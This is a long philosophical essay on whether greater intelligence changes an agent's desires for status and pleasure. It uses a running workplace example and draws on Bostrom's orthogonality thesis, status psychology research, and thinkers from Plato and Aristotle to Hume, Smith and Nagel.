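# Does greater intelligence change what an agent wants? Status, gratification and the orthogonality thesis

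## What the question asks

Moral philosophers, psychologists and, more recently, artificial intelligence researchers have asked whether greater intelligence changes what an agent wants. An agent here is anything that acts in pursuit of aims, whether a person or a machine. Much of the argument concerns the love of pleasure and the love of status, which many people expect the very intelligent to outgrow. People who answer yes often have quite different changes in mind, and a single case is enough to distinguish them.

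Ruth is deputy head of her firm's accounts department, and she wants to be its head. She wants the higher salary, expects the post to bring her colleagues' respect, and likes the thought of her name on the door. Suppose she wakes up one morning far more intelligent. Does she still want the job? The example is only useful if intelligence is defined narrowly. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) takes it to be skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Having more of that skill does not by itself make Ruth kinder, calmer or a better judge of what is worth having.

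### What could change in her

Ruth may simply pursue the post more effectively. Until now she has worked late where the director can see her and told everyone how much the post would mean to her. Choi and Anderson (2024), in *Be careful what you wish for*, give her a reason to stop. They had 606 adults read about an imaginary colleague, hard-working and pleasant in every version, and rate on a seven-point scale how much respect, admiration and status they would grant. The colleague averaged 4.79 when driven by a wish for status, 5.91 when driven by a wish to achieve, and 5.87 when no motive was stated. Tracy and Witkower (2026), in *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, report that people who show pride without clear evidence of merit can likewise lose respect or acceptance, even where the display raises their rank.

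A more intelligent Ruth would anticipate all this. She would hide her ambition, praise her rivals and let somebody else put her name forward. Observers would think she had risen above office politics, but her goals would not have changed.

Or she may discover that she was wrong about something. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, when it holds petrol. Once he learns the truth, he no longer wants to drink what is in the bottle, but he still wants gin and will presumably look for another bottle. Ruth assumed that the headship would bring respect. But a person can have authority without respect, like the supervisor described in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015), who got his job through nepotism and whose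 subordinates think little of him. If Ruth works out that the accounts staff regard every head as the director's errand boy, her intelligence will have removed her desire for the promotion but not her desire for respect, which she will look for somewhere else.

Williams adds a subtler case, in which someone wants a thing because she has never properly imagined it. Ruth pictures an ordinary Thursday at work, when she has to attend a budget meeting and fire someone, and finds she no longer wants the job. It is hard to say whether she has corrected a belief, since she already knew about the meetings.

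Ruth's desires can also conflict. She wants her evenings with her son as well, and has never considered the two desires together. Deliberation, as Williams describes it, can satisfy both by putting one after the other, for example by leaving the promotion for three years, until her son has left home. Where no such arrangement works, she can ask which matters more to her, which Williams says need not mean measuring both on a common scale. A better planner will find arrangements that a worse one misses. When there are none, intelligence only makes the conflict clear, and the outcome depends on how much Ruth cares about each thing. She gives up the evenings if esteem matters more to her and the promotion if her son does, so the same gain in intelligence could make her act more ambitiously or less.

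The remaining possibility is that Ruth gains or loses something she wants for its own sake. Such an aim is a final goal, while an aim she has only because it helps her achieve something else is an instrumental goal. Her motivational structure consists of her final goals, their relative strength and the way they produce her other desires. Ruth might have no false beliefs about the job and no conflict over it, yet find that admiration no longer attracts her, even when she would give up nothing to get it. Or she might wake up with a passion for number theory that doesn't help her get anything she wanted before.

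Bostrom thinks an agent usually has reason to resist changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. An intelligent agent will, however, constantly revise its instrumental goals as it learns. He allows exceptions for final goals. Someone deciding to have a child may foresee that she will come to value the child for its own sake, though she does not particularly like children now. People whose final goals are inconsistent may also want to change some of them to reduce the inconsistency. Settling a conflict between goals can therefore involve changing one, and it will often be hard to say which of the two is happening in a real case.

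It also matters why the goal disappeared. If a drug made Ruth more intelligent and, as a side effect, dulled her pleasure in applause, she would lose her love of applause, but not because of anything she understood. Philosophers mostly argue about whether understanding could remove such a goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), there is relatively little mystery about where instrumental desires come from, since people reason their way to them from desires they already have. The origin of desires for things in themselves is much more controversial.

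### Intelligence, wisdom and the things people want

If intelligence is defined broadly enough to include good judgment about what is worth wanting, the claim that it cures a craving for applause becomes true by definition. No evidence could count against the claim, because if Ruth still craved applause, she would just not be intelligent enough yet. Even careful writers can easily slip between definitions. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies three conceptions of intelligence in Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*: the ability to perform most human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity of general cognitive effectiveness, and skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A result about one of these may not apply to the others.

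Wisdom is good judgement about what is worth pursuing and how to live. Bostrom lists values that people stereotypically associate with it, such as benevolence, contemplation, humility, indifference to possessions and a taste for simple pleasures. People probably expect a brilliant mind not to care about status partly because they picture a sage, who is both intelligent and wise. Contentment is distinct from both qualities and means satisfaction with one's life or situation. The closest thing psychologists measure is life satisfaction, which Anderson and colleagues describe as a global assessment of all aspects of a person's life. Ruth could be content because she got the promotion or because she stopped wanting it. She could also lose her ambition and be miserable.

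Gratification is pleasure or reward, usually immediate, that an agent seeks for its own sake. A good planner will often pass up a small pleasure today for a larger one next month, and observers can mistake that patience for indifference to pleasure.

Status is the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give an agent. It varies between groups. Anderson and colleagues point out that a woman may have high status at work and low status in her family. Researchers also call status prestige, and they contrast it with dominance, which is rank gained by force or intimidation. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White drew this contrast in *The evolution of prestige* (2001), and Tracy and Witkower treat prestige and dominance as separate strategies that both work. More intelligence might help Ruth with either, but wanting to be admired is different from wanting to frighten people. *Whither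 dominance?* describes personality questionnaires in which "dominance" covers assertiveness and a wish for control, leadership and attention, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that someone bullies others.

People also seem to want more status than others have. In a laboratory experiment with 226 participants, *Striving for superiority* found that people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it. If that holds generally, the people in an office could not all have the status they want, however intelligent they all became.

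### Respect as an end and as a means

Ruth may want her colleagues' respect for its own sake, for what it brings, or for both reasons. It is common to have both. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. Choi and Anderson describe a new employee, Kevin, who wants status purely as a means. In one version he believes it will advance his own career, and in the other he believes it will let him help his team. Anderson and colleagues argue that people want status as an end in itself, but other psychologists dispute this.

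An instrumental desire depends on a belief about what satisfying it will achieve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rational person's instrumental desire grows with the strength of the desire behind it and with how useful the means appears. Suppose Ruth wants the director's respect because she thinks he approves proposals from people he respects. Her desire should fade if she works out that he reads only the cost column, and grow if she works out that he approves nothing without a well-regarded sponsor. So better reasoning can weaken or strengthen an instrumental desire for status. Anyone who expects it to weaken the desire is assuming that status is less useful than most people think, which may be true in some places and false in others.

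If Ruth wants respect as an end, her desire does not depend on believing that respect is useful, so learning that it is useless would give her no reason to stop wanting it. By reasoning, Ruth can work out how to win respect, what she would have to give up for it and which of her other aims it obstructs. One way to find out whether she wants respect as an end or as a means would be to give her everything it might have brought (the salary, the budget, the approved proposals) but withhold the respect. If she still felt that something was missing, she wanted respect at least partly as an end. Most people presumably want status both as an end and as a means, so learning that it gets them nothing else would weaken the desire without ending it.

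### Possible, correlated, caused

The sentence "intelligent people don't care about status" can mean several claims that need different evidence. The weakest claim in this area is that high intelligence and a strong desire for status can exist together in one agent. A single brilliant and vain person proves it. For agents that do not exist yet, the claim has to be supported by argument, and the best-known version is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He adds that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build. A possible combination can also be rare, since one vain genius in a billion people would be enough to prove it possible.

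A claim about correlation concerns how intelligence and the desire for status go together in some population. The evidence for it is a pair of measurements on many people, such as test scores and questionnaire answers. Such evidence can leave the cause of a correlation open, as Choi and Anderson's work on a neighbouring question shows. They first asked 164 employed people to rate three coworkers each. The more a coworker seemed to want status, the less of it the raters gave (a small effect, with a coefficient of −0.12, and −0.14 when they repeated the study with 352 people). The ratings alone don't show why. Visible ambition may put people off, people who get little respect may come to crave it, or a rater who dislikes a colleague may mark him down on everything.

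So Choi and Anderson ran experiments. In one, 387 participants imagined meeting a new employee whose personality report put his desire for status at either the 96th or the 4th percentile. The ambitious newcomer got 4.53 on the seven-point scale and the unambitious one got 5.31. Because the employee was new and the experimenters had written the reports, neither an existing lack of respect nor an old grudge could explain the difference. This is evidence that the desire for status caused it, though only among imaginary strangers, not real colleagues.

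Nobody can assign intelligence in this way, at least to people, so a correlation between intelligence and the desire for status could have several explanations. Intelligent people might care less about status because they already have plenty of it, in which case making Ruth more intelligent would not change her wish. Ambitious children might study harder and score better on tests, which would produce a positive correlation even if intelligence had no effect on ambition. Finding no correlation would not show that intelligence has no effect, because it might weaken the desire directly while also bringing people success that strengthens it, and the two effects could cancel out.

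The causal claim is about what happens when one agent becomes more intelligent. Testing it requires comparing the same agent before and after, or similar agents of whom only some get the increase. Anderson and colleagues review this kind of evidence on whether status makes people happier. One study followed business students from their course into their first jobs and found that their well-being rose and fell with their status. Comparing each student with herself over time is better than comparing different students at one moment, but a graduate whose status changes has usually changed her salary too, and perhaps her city. An experiment avoided this problem by asking people to imagine talking to somebody of much higher or lower status. Those who were made to feel higher in status reported greater well-being, but imagining a conversation is very different from experiencing a change in status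 over a career.

Proof that greater intelligence reduces the desire for status would not refute the claim that a highly intelligent agent can still have that desire. If extra intelligence lowered everyone's desire for status a little, many brilliant people could still crave applause. One such person would refute only the much stronger claim that enough intelligence must eliminate the desire.

Even a clean experiment on Ruth herself could mislead. Suppose she becomes more intelligent and stops campaigning for the promotion. She may be hiding her ambition, she may have learned that the post brings no respect, she may have chosen her evenings at home instead, or she may no longer want admiration at all. Her behavior at the office would look the same in all four cases. We would learn more by offering her the admiration of her colleagues without taking up any of her time, and with nobody watching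 how she answers.

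## From Plato to Rousseau on understanding and the love of honour

Philosophers in Athens were already arguing in the fourth century BC about whether understanding can overcome a craving. Socrates, in Plato's *Protagoras* (W. R. M. Lamb's translation, 1924), thinks that knowledge is enough to govern a person. He says at 352b–c that most people disagree. They think a man may know what is best and do something else, because anger, pleasure, love or fear can drag his knowledge about like a slave. Socrates says this never happens, and his argument starts from what people mean when they call a pleasure bad.

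A man gives in to food, drink or sex and says afterwards that he knew better but was overcome by pleasure. People call such indulgence bad because it leads to illness and poverty, which are bad because they are painful. They call surgery and military service good, although both hurt, because they bring health and safety. Socrates infers that people judge everything by pleasure and pain, so "good" and "pleasant" are two names for one thing. The man's excuse then becomes the absurd claim that he did something bad because the good overcame him, which can only mean that he took a greater evil in exchange for a smaller good.

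Socrates thinks nobody would knowingly make that trade, so the man must have misjudged the amounts. Pleasures, like objects, look bigger when they are near. The remedy at 356d–e is an art of measurement, which would let people compare tonight's pleasure with next month's pain at their true sizes. Being overcome by pleasure is therefore a kind of ignorance, and at 358c–d Plato has everyone present agree that no one willingly goes after what he thinks bad.

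If Socrates is right, a much better planner would have no trouble with temptation, but she would care about pleasure as much as before, because the art of measurement only helps her find the most of it. Ruth, the deputy head of accounts who wants the top job, could use it to work out whether ten years of her colleagues' admiration would please her more than ten years of evenings with her son, and she might find that it would.

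The argument also works only if every good is an amount of the same thing. Protagoras hesitates over this at 351d, where he says that some pleasant things are not good, and scholars disagree about whether Plato believed it or had Socrates borrow it from the crowd. If admiration and a child's company are different kinds of good, Ruth can know that the evenings matter more and still miss something they don't contain. Even if there is a single scale, Socrates still assumes that whoever sees the larger amount will want it more, which his opponents deny. Someone who keeps smoking though she can state her odds of lung cancer accurately does not seem to have measured anything wrongly.

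### The part of the soul that wants honour

Plato's *Republic* can account for the smoker. At 439b–c Socrates considers thirsty people who refuse to drink. He argues that the same part of a person cannot pull in opposite directions at once, so the thirst must belong to one part of the soul and the refusal to another, which calculates. He then tells the story of Leontius, who notices corpses at the place of execution on his way up from the port. Leontius wants to look and is disgusted at the idea. He covers his head for a while, then gives in, runs up with his eyes wide open and angrily tells his eyes to take their fill of the fine spectacle. Leontius does not seem to have miscalculated. Plato takes his anger as evidence of a third part, spirit, which normally sides with reason against appetite.

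Plato also puts the love of honour in spirit. At 581a–b he has Socrates describe spirit as wholly set on predominance, victory and good repute. This description combines dominance with status, so a man who frightens his rivals and a man whom they admire both satisfy the same part of the soul. The part with which people learn cares least of the three about wealth and reputation, but it has a desire of its own. Singpurwalla, in *Why Spirit Is the Natural Ally of Reason*, describes this part as wanting the truth, including the truth about how to live, and as moving people to act on what they discover. David Hume later denied that reason could move anyone in this way.

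Plato doesn't say that cleverer people care less about honour. In his account, any of the three parts of the soul can rule a person. A man ruled by spirit values learning only for the honour it brings, but he can still be very good at learning.

Plato also doesn't think that people acquire spirit by reasoning. He says at 441a–b that children are full of spirit from birth, while most of them come to reason late and some never do. Music and gymnastics train spirit to cooperate with reason, and a bad upbringing corrupts it. The best person still has spirit, but it responds to reason like a dog that comes back when the shepherd calls. So the wise person of the *Republic* keeps a love of honour that training has shaped.

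### Whether the philosopher is the best judge

In Book IX (580d–583a), Plato argues that the honour-lover is also missing out. McAleer points out in *The Republic's Second Question Answered* that the question there is which life is best for a human being, and that Socrates does not presuppose a moral answer.

1. Each part of the soul has its own kind of pleasure, and there are three types of people, according to which part rules: lovers of gain, of honour and of wisdom. Each type says that its own life is the most pleasant.
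2. To settle the dispute, a judge needs experience, intelligence and discussion.
3. The philosopher has the most experience. He has known the pleasures of gain since childhood, and he knows the pleasure of honour because honour comes to anyone who succeeds, whether rich, brave or wise. Only he has tasted the pleasure of knowing the truth.
4. Only his experience comes with intelligence, and discussion is mainly his instrument.
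5. So his verdict is the most reliable. The life of learning is the most pleasant, the life of honour comes second and the life of gain last.

Plato's claim that the philosopher has experienced all three pleasures, those of gain, honour and learning, is doubtful. The philosopher has been honoured for being wise, but he has not spent thirty years trying to win an office and then won it. Plato says that the lover of gain cannot easily taste the pleasure of learning even if he is eager to, which suggests that some pleasures are open only to people who have built their lives around them. If that is true of learning, it may also be true of honour, in which case nobody has properly tasted all three.

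There is a selection problem as well. Plato's judges are people in whom the love of learning already rules. Take somebody who studied philosophy for ten years, enjoyed it, and left for politics because she enjoyed that more. Plato would class her as a lover of honour, and her vote would not count. (John Stuart Mill's competent judges, in the nineteenth century, face a similar difficulty.)

The appeal to discussion looks rigged, since it picks the test at which philosophers do best. Plato acknowledges the problem when he has Socrates grant that if wealth were the test, the lover of gain's opinions would be the truest. He could reasonably reply that "which life is the most pleasant?" is a question, and people answer questions by thinking and talking. But judging pleasures also requires being able to feel them, just as a wine judge needs a palate however well he argues.

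If the verdict is correct anyway, it would be good evidence about a pleasure Ruth may never have had. She would have a reason to try to become a person in whom the love of learning rules, if she wants the most pleasant life and could change in that way. The second condition is a large assumption, because Plato gives each part of the soul its own pleasure, and what a philosopher finds sweetest may be rather dull for a woman whose curiosity is weak. Ruth also may not be after pleasure. She wants respect, and learning that geometry is more pleasant does not bear on that. At 583b Plato adds a further argument, that pleasures other than those of the intelligence are not altogether real.

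### Aristotle on honour and cleverness

In *Nicomachean Ethics* I.5, Aristotle asks whether honour is the highest good, as accomplished and practical people tend to believe. He thinks it is too superficial, because it depends on the people who give it, while the good ought to be a person's own and hard to take away. He adds that people seem to pursue honour "in order that they may be assured of their goodness" (trans. W. D. Ross). They want sensible people who know them to honour them for their virtue, so by their own standards virtue must be better than honour.

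The point about reassurance matters most for Ruth, because it makes the desire for honour instrumental. If she wants her colleagues' respect because she is unsure whether she is any good, she would need it less if she became a better judge of her own work. She would probably also become fussier about whose respect she wanted. But this only applies to people who seek honour as reassurance, and Aristotle doesn't think everyone always does. Later in the chapter he says people love honour for its own sake. In VII.4 he lists it among the things worth choosing in themselves, which people deserve blame only for pursuing to excess.

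The best person in Aristotle's ethics still cares about status. The magnanimous man of IV.3, whom Aristotle describes as good in the highest degree, claims great honours because he deserves them. Great honours from good people please him moderately, and he despises honours from just anybody or for trifling things. He does not treat even honour as a very great thing, but he likes to be superior. He is ashamed to receive favours and has a better memory for the favours he does than for those he receives. In IV.4 Aristotle adds that a person can want honour too much, too little or as one should, and remarks that Greek has no name for the right amount.

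Aristotle does not think that intelligence in the narrow sense is enough to make someone want the right amount of honour. In VI.12 he defines cleverness as the ability to do what leads to a target we have set ourselves, and to hit it. Cleverness deserves praise if the target is noble and is ruthless if the target is bad. This ability is very nearly what Bostrom means by intelligence, and it does not correct the target. Practical wisdom, which some translators call prudence, requires cleverness, but it also requires virtue, because virtue makes people aim at the right thing.

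Aristotle also makes a claim about human psychology, which keeps this from being true merely by definition. He says that wickedness distorts people and deceives them about what to aim at. He thinks there are truths about which ends to pursue, and that only a person of good character sees them. A sudden gain in cleverness would not give someone that character. Readers who doubt that there are such truths can accept his distinction without the rest of his view.

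Aristotle also thinks that someone can have the right aim and fail to act on it. He says in VII.2 that Socrates's view plainly contradicts the observed facts, since a person who lacks self-control does not think, before temptation arrives, that he ought to give in. He explains in VII.3 that a man can have knowledge without using it, like someone asleep, mad or drunk. The man believes that he should not eat sweet things, but he also believes that sweet things are pleasant and that this thing is sweet. When he has an appetite for sweets, he acts on these last two beliefs. He may recite the rule while he eats, but Aristotle compares that to a drunk reciting the verses of Empedocles.

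Aristotle ends up closer to Socrates than he began, since he agrees that emotion does not overpower systematic knowledge. He thinks it overpowers only the grasp of the particular case. The remaining difference matters for anyone hoping that intelligence brings restraint, because Aristotle holds that a clever person can lack self-control, though a practically wise one cannot (VII.10). He compares the person who lacks it to a city that has good laws but doesn't use them. Strictly, he keeps the term for bodily pleasures, but he allows that people can also lack self-control "in respect of honor". That would describe Ruth if she had decided that her evenings matter more but stayed late anyway because the director was still in the building.

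### Epicurus on empty desires

Epicurus, who taught in Athens a generation after Aristotle, thought that people could argue themselves out of many desires. In the *Letter to Menoeceus* (127) he divides desires into natural and empty, and natural desires into necessary and merely natural. Necessary desires are for things we need for happiness, bodily comfort or life itself. An ancient note on *Principal Doctrine* 29 gives examples. Wanting a drink when thirsty is natural and necessary. Wanting expensive food is natural but unnecessary, because it varies a pleasure without removing any pain. Wanting crowns and statues in one's honour is neither natural nor necessary.

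In *Principal Doctrine* 7, Epicurus says that some people wanted to become famous and admired because they thought it would make them safe from other people. If their lives are safe, he says, they have obtained a natural good, but if not, they lack what they wanted from the start. He thought most of them had chosen badly, and in *Principal Doctrine* 14 he recommends a quiet life away from the crowd as the purest source of security.

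Epicurus thinks that once a man learns that famous men have more enemies, he stops wanting fame and seeks safety in a quiet garden with his friends instead. He treats the desire for immortality in the same way. At *Menoeceus* 124 he says that people who really grasp that death is nothing to them stop longing for endless life. Grasping this takes more than hearing it once, and at the end of the letter he tells Menoeceus to practise these thoughts day and night.

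This method can remove any desire that depends on a mistake, such as a wish for banquets in someone who thinks plain food could never satisfy him. It can't remove thirst, and Epicurus does not want it to. It also can't remove a desire that depends on a true belief. In a city where thugs rob the obscure and leave the well-connected alone, a man who seeks a reputation to keep himself safe is reasoning correctly, and *Principal Doctrine* 7 seems to allow for this.

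The harder case is somebody who wants honour as an end. Epicurus would presumably say that she is mistaken too, because she thinks honour good when it is not. But he holds that pleasure is the good, and applause does give her pleasure. He can still tell her that pursuing honour brings too much worry and rivalry, but that is a calculation about means, and it might come out differently for someone who is hard to upset and has a safe job. Epicurus may have known this. Plutarch reports in *On Tranquillity of Mind* (465f–466a) that he advised people who love honour by nature to go into politics, because a quiet life would disturb them more. Plutarch was a critic of the school, so the report needs some caution. If it is accurate, Epicurus thought that some people's love of honour would survive his teaching.

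### Rousseau on comparison

Plato, Aristotle and Epicurus all thought reason could restrain or correct the love of honour, but Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought reason had helped to produce it. His *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755), usually called the second Discourse, distinguishes two kinds of self-love. *Amour de soi* is an animal's natural concern for its own preservation. *Amour-propre* is a concern for how one ranks against others, and Rousseau says in note XV that it arises only in society. He imagines that the earliest humans lived alone and could not have had *amour-propre*, because it comes from comparisons they were unable to make.

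Part II describes how the comparisons began. People learned to trap and outwit other animals, noticed that they were superior to them, and first felt pride in their species. Later they settled in huts and gathered to sing and dance around a large tree. Everyone began to look at the others and to want to be looked at. They most admired the best singers, the best dancers and the most eloquent speakers, and came to value public esteem. Once rank depended on such qualities, people who lacked them had a reason to fake them. By the end of the Discourse, social man depends on other people's opinions even for the sense of his own existence.

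Rousseau says in Part I that reason engenders *amour-propre* and that reflection strengthens it. He argues that, apart from simple natural impulses, people can want only what they have an idea of. He tells of a Carib who sells his cotton bed in the morning and comes back weeping in the evening to buy it again, because he had not foreseen that he would need it that night. Socrates's art of measurement would have prevented this mistake. But someone who can think ahead to tonight can also think ahead to next year's feast, and so can want to be the best singer there.

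Epicurus and Rousseau both think that the craving for distinction depends on thoughts, and that people could live without it. They disagree about what more thinking would do to the craving, because they disagree about whether those thoughts are false. Fame may well fail to bring safety, and a man who finds this out loses his reason for wanting it. But Rousseau's best singer at the tree really is the best singer. Examining the comparison more carefully will only make her surer of this, and will make the second-best singer surer that he is second.

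It is less clear how far this applies to an adult who becomes more intelligent. Rousseau calls his history hypothetical, and it describes how creatures that could not compare themselves with one another came to do so. Ruth made that change as a small child. The people Rousseau describes also began to live near one another while they learned to reason, so his history can't show how much of the change came from reasoning and how much from having neighbours.

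Plato's remark about children is a problem for Rousseau too, since children seem to have spirit long before they can reflect. Rousseau could answer that a furious two-year-old is not yet comparing herself with anyone. That is plausible for rage, but Plato assigns rage and the love of honour to the same part of the soul. If he is right, the love of honour has a source that is present before children compare themselves with anyone.

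Rousseau does give a reason to doubt that more reasoning must weaken the concern for rank. A more intelligent Ruth could think of more people to compare herself with, including the heads of accounts at other firms, and could guess more accurately what each of them thought of her. Rousseau thought philosophers shared this concern. He says near the end of Part II that the frenzy to distinguish oneself has given the world both its conquerors and its philosophers.

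## From Hume to Parfit on whether reason can create or remove a desire

Rousseau thought reasoning had helped to produce the concern for rank. Sixteen years before him, David Hume had argued that reasoning alone can neither produce a desire nor remove one. He made the argument in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section in Book 2 of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume thought there was no struggle between reason and passion, although moralists since Plato had described one and urged people to side with reason. He used "passion" for desires and emotions of every kind, including some so quiet that people hardly feel them.

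### What Hume lets reason do

Hume divides reasoning into working out how ideas relate to one another, as mathematicians do, and learning from experience what causes what. He thinks it clear that mathematics never moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what the total will pay for. Causal reasoning is closer to action, but Hume thinks it also depends on a prior desire. Someone who expects pleasure from a thing is drawn to it and to whatever she believes will bring it about. If she cared about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that one leads to the other would not move her.

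Hume infers that reason cannot hold a desire back either. Only an opposing impulse can stop an impulse, and if reason could supply one, it could also move people to act when no desire stood in the way, which he has just denied. So he concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions."

Hume's conclusion follows if his first step is right, but he supports that step with examples in which someone already wants something. An opponent can reply that he picked the wrong examples, and that people sometimes come to want a thing because they see a reason to want it.

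Hume also has an argument that does not depend on examples. Something can conflict with truth only if it represents the world, as a belief does. A passion, he says, represents nothing, so reason cannot contradict it. When he is angry, his anger no more refers to some other thing than his being thirsty, or sick, or more than five feet tall. This is hard to accept, because people are nearly always angry at someone about something. The wish for admiration also has a content, that certain people admire one. Later Humeans mostly concede that desires have content and look for another difference between desires and beliefs.

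Hume allows two exceptions. A passion may depend on a belief in something that does not exist, as when someone longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and stops longing for it once he is convinced that it isn't. Or someone may want to do something only because he expects it to bring him something else, and become indifferent to it when he learns that it won't. Even then, Hume says, only the belief is unreasonable. If a passion involves neither mistake, it is not contrary to reason, however monstrous or self-destructive it is. His examples include preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, and preferring what he admits is his own lesser good.

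Hume also says, too optimistically, that a passion gives way as soon as we see the mistake behind it. A visitor who knows that the glass floor of a tower will hold her may still be terrified to step on it. Her fear suggests that good reasoning will remove fewer desires in practice than Hume expects, though it doesn't refute him, since reason did not create the fear.

Hume thinks that people who say they have felt reason win are misdescribing a struggle between two passions. Some desires, such as kindness to children and the love of life, can move a person without agitating her, and people mistake them for reason because reasoning is calm too. Hume would say that Plato's thirsty man who refuses to drink loves life more than he wants water. If Ruth goes home at five although the director is still in the building, her affection for her son has outweighed her wish for the director's good opinion.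 Hume takes strength of mind to be the habit of letting calm passions prevail over violent ones. He does not think that understanding guarantees this habit. Unlike Socrates, he thinks that people often knowingly act against their interest, and that which passion prevails depends on their character and mood.

### The love of fame

In *Of the love of fame*, an earlier section of the *Treatise*, Hume explains the wish for admiration by sympathy, his name for the way people catch one another's feelings, and does not count it among the basic instincts. When a colleague admires Ruth, she reads the signs in his face and forms an idea of what he feels. Because the idea concerns Ruth herself, and she is always vividly aware of herself, it becomes livelier until she shares his feeling and is proud. She also treats his opinion as evidence that she is good at her job, which is welcome because she knows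 she is biased in her own favour.

Hume thinks this explanation fits the details better than an instinct for fame would. People care most about approval from those they respect, whereas an instinct would make anybody's good opinion equally pleasing, since a fool's judgement is as much another person's judgement as a wise man's. They also get little pleasure from praise for qualities they know they lack, so a soldier does not much mind whether people call him eloquent. Men of good family who lose their money often prefer to do humble work among strangers because, Hume says, contempt hurts most when it comes from people who are both related to us and close by.

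This evidence is suggestive, but an instinct can be selective. Hungry people, for example, still prefer some foods to others. G. J. Mattey points out in his notes on the *Treatise* that Francis Hutcheson, an older philosopher, had explained the pleasure of praise by an original sense of honour, without appealing to sympathy.

Both of Hume's exceptions apply to the wish for admiration. One covers false beliefs. Suppose Ruth's colleagues applaud her sales forecast, and she learns that the director told them to, so the admiration she enjoyed did not exist. Or suppose the admiration is real, but she discovers that a junior corrected her figures before anyone saw them, so she lacks the skill they admire. In either case her pleasure in this applause should fade. The other exception covers her methods, so she would give up boasting once she saw that it put people off.

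If Ruth reasoned better, she would therefore become fussier about praise, rather like Aristotle's magnanimous man. But Hume admits that plagiarists love praise they know they have not earned. He says that they are daydreaming, and that other people's belief makes the daydream feel more solid. Ruth might likewise know exactly what the junior did and still enjoy the praise.

Sympathy is also not a piece of reasoning, so a cleverer person could not find a flaw in it. Hume says that even "men of the greatest judgment and understanding" find it very hard to follow their own reason or inclination against that of their friends. His ruined gentlemen get relief by moving to another town, though they presumably already understood their situation before they left. Sympathy explains why Ruth enjoys admiration, but she does not seek admiration as a means to sympathising with anyone, so learning where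 the desire came from would give her no reason to drop it.

### Smith's argument from direction of fit

Philosophers now use "Humean theory of motivation" to mean that a belief moves an agent to act only together with a desire that the belief did not create. This claim is narrower than Hume's own. Its best-known defence is Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). The paper concerns motivating reasons, the states that explain why somebody acts, and leaves aside normative reasons, which count in favour of an action. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the difference with a man standing on somebody's foot. He has a normative reason to get off, but his motivating reason for staying is that he wants to hurt the other person and believes that this hurts.

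Smith's argument depends on what philosophers call direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe suggested the idea in 1957 with a story about a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match his basket, he should change what is in the basket, whereas the detective should correct his list. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's. *Direction of Fit* (2013), an encyclopedia entry, calls the direction for beliefs mind-to-world and the direction for desires world-to-mind.

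1. Anyone who has a motivating reason has, among other things, a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state with the shopper's direction of fit. The state persists when the person sees that the world is not yet as it represents, and it disposes her to change the world.
3. Desires have this direction of fit, and beliefs have the opposite one.
4. So anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire.

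The third premise needs more than a metaphor, so Smith describes what beliefs and desires tend to do. If Ruth believes that she is head of accounts and then sees somebody else's name on the door, her belief tends to disappear. If she wants to be head, her desire tends to persist when she sees the name, and it disposes her to do something about it. A single state could not be both a belief and a desire of this kind, because it would have to both disappear and persist when she sees the name.

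David Sobel and David Copp (2001) offer two counterexamples to Smith's test. One man goes on believing that his lottery number will come up tonight although he has never won anything, and a basketball fan stops wanting his team to win as soon as it falls behind. By Smith's test, the man's belief looks like a desire and the fan's desire looks like a belief, which seems wrong. Smith's use of "sees" is also a problem. A stick in water looks bent, but people still believe it is straight, so appearances alone do not remove beliefs. If "seeing" already means believing what one sees, Smith has used belief to explain what belief is.

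Danielle Bromwich (2010) thinks that a single state could have both directions of fit if it had them towards different things. Someone who believes that adultery is wrong would give up the belief if she found a decisive argument against it. The same belief also disposes her to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong. Smith's test doesn't rule this out. Other philosophers go further. Smith (1989) names Mark Platts and John McDowell among those who think that motivating reasons can consist solely of cognitive states, such as beliefs.

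Some critics attack the link between desire and action by citing people with severe depression, who report that they badly want to do things but have no motivation to do them. A Humean can answer that the motivation is there but too faint to notice. That answer may well be right, but the theory becomes very hard to test if Humeans can always postulate an unnoticed desire or motive. Defenders sometimes recommend the theory for its simplicity instead, since it explains every action with beliefs and desires, but *How Simple is the Humean Theory of Motivation?* (2022) finds several problems with that argument.

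For Ruth, the most important difficulty is that Smith's four steps, even if they succeed, show only that a desire is present whenever somebody acts for a reason. They don't show where the desire came from, so an anti-Humean can say that a belief produced it a moment earlier. Philip Pettit complained in the same year, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), that Smith had neither highlighted the central issue between the two sides nor settled it. Iain Law notes in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* that Humeans accept that beliefs often trigger motivation. For example, a woman who realises that the building is on fire will want to leave at once. Humeans add that she already wanted to stay alive, and that the same belief would not move somebody who lacked that desire.

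A Humean who wants to close this gap needs a further claim about reasoning. In *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Neil Sinhababu (2008) starts from the thesis that action requires desire and adds that reasoning can change a person's desires only if a desire is among its premises. If that is true, Ruth can reason her way from wanting respect to wanting a promotion, but she cannot reason her way from facts alone to wanting respect. The added claim is about psychology, though, and direction of fit does not prove it.

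### Nagel and Korsgaard on reason as a source of desire

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel had questioned this claim about the source of desires. He agrees that anyone who acts intentionally has a desire to do what they do. But he thinks that some desires come over people, as hunger does, while others result from deliberation. A man who sees that his refrigerator is empty and wants to go shopping has a desire of the second kind, but hunger explains it, so a Humean can accept this case. Nagel thinks that in other cases, recognizing a reason explains the desire without any earlier desire.

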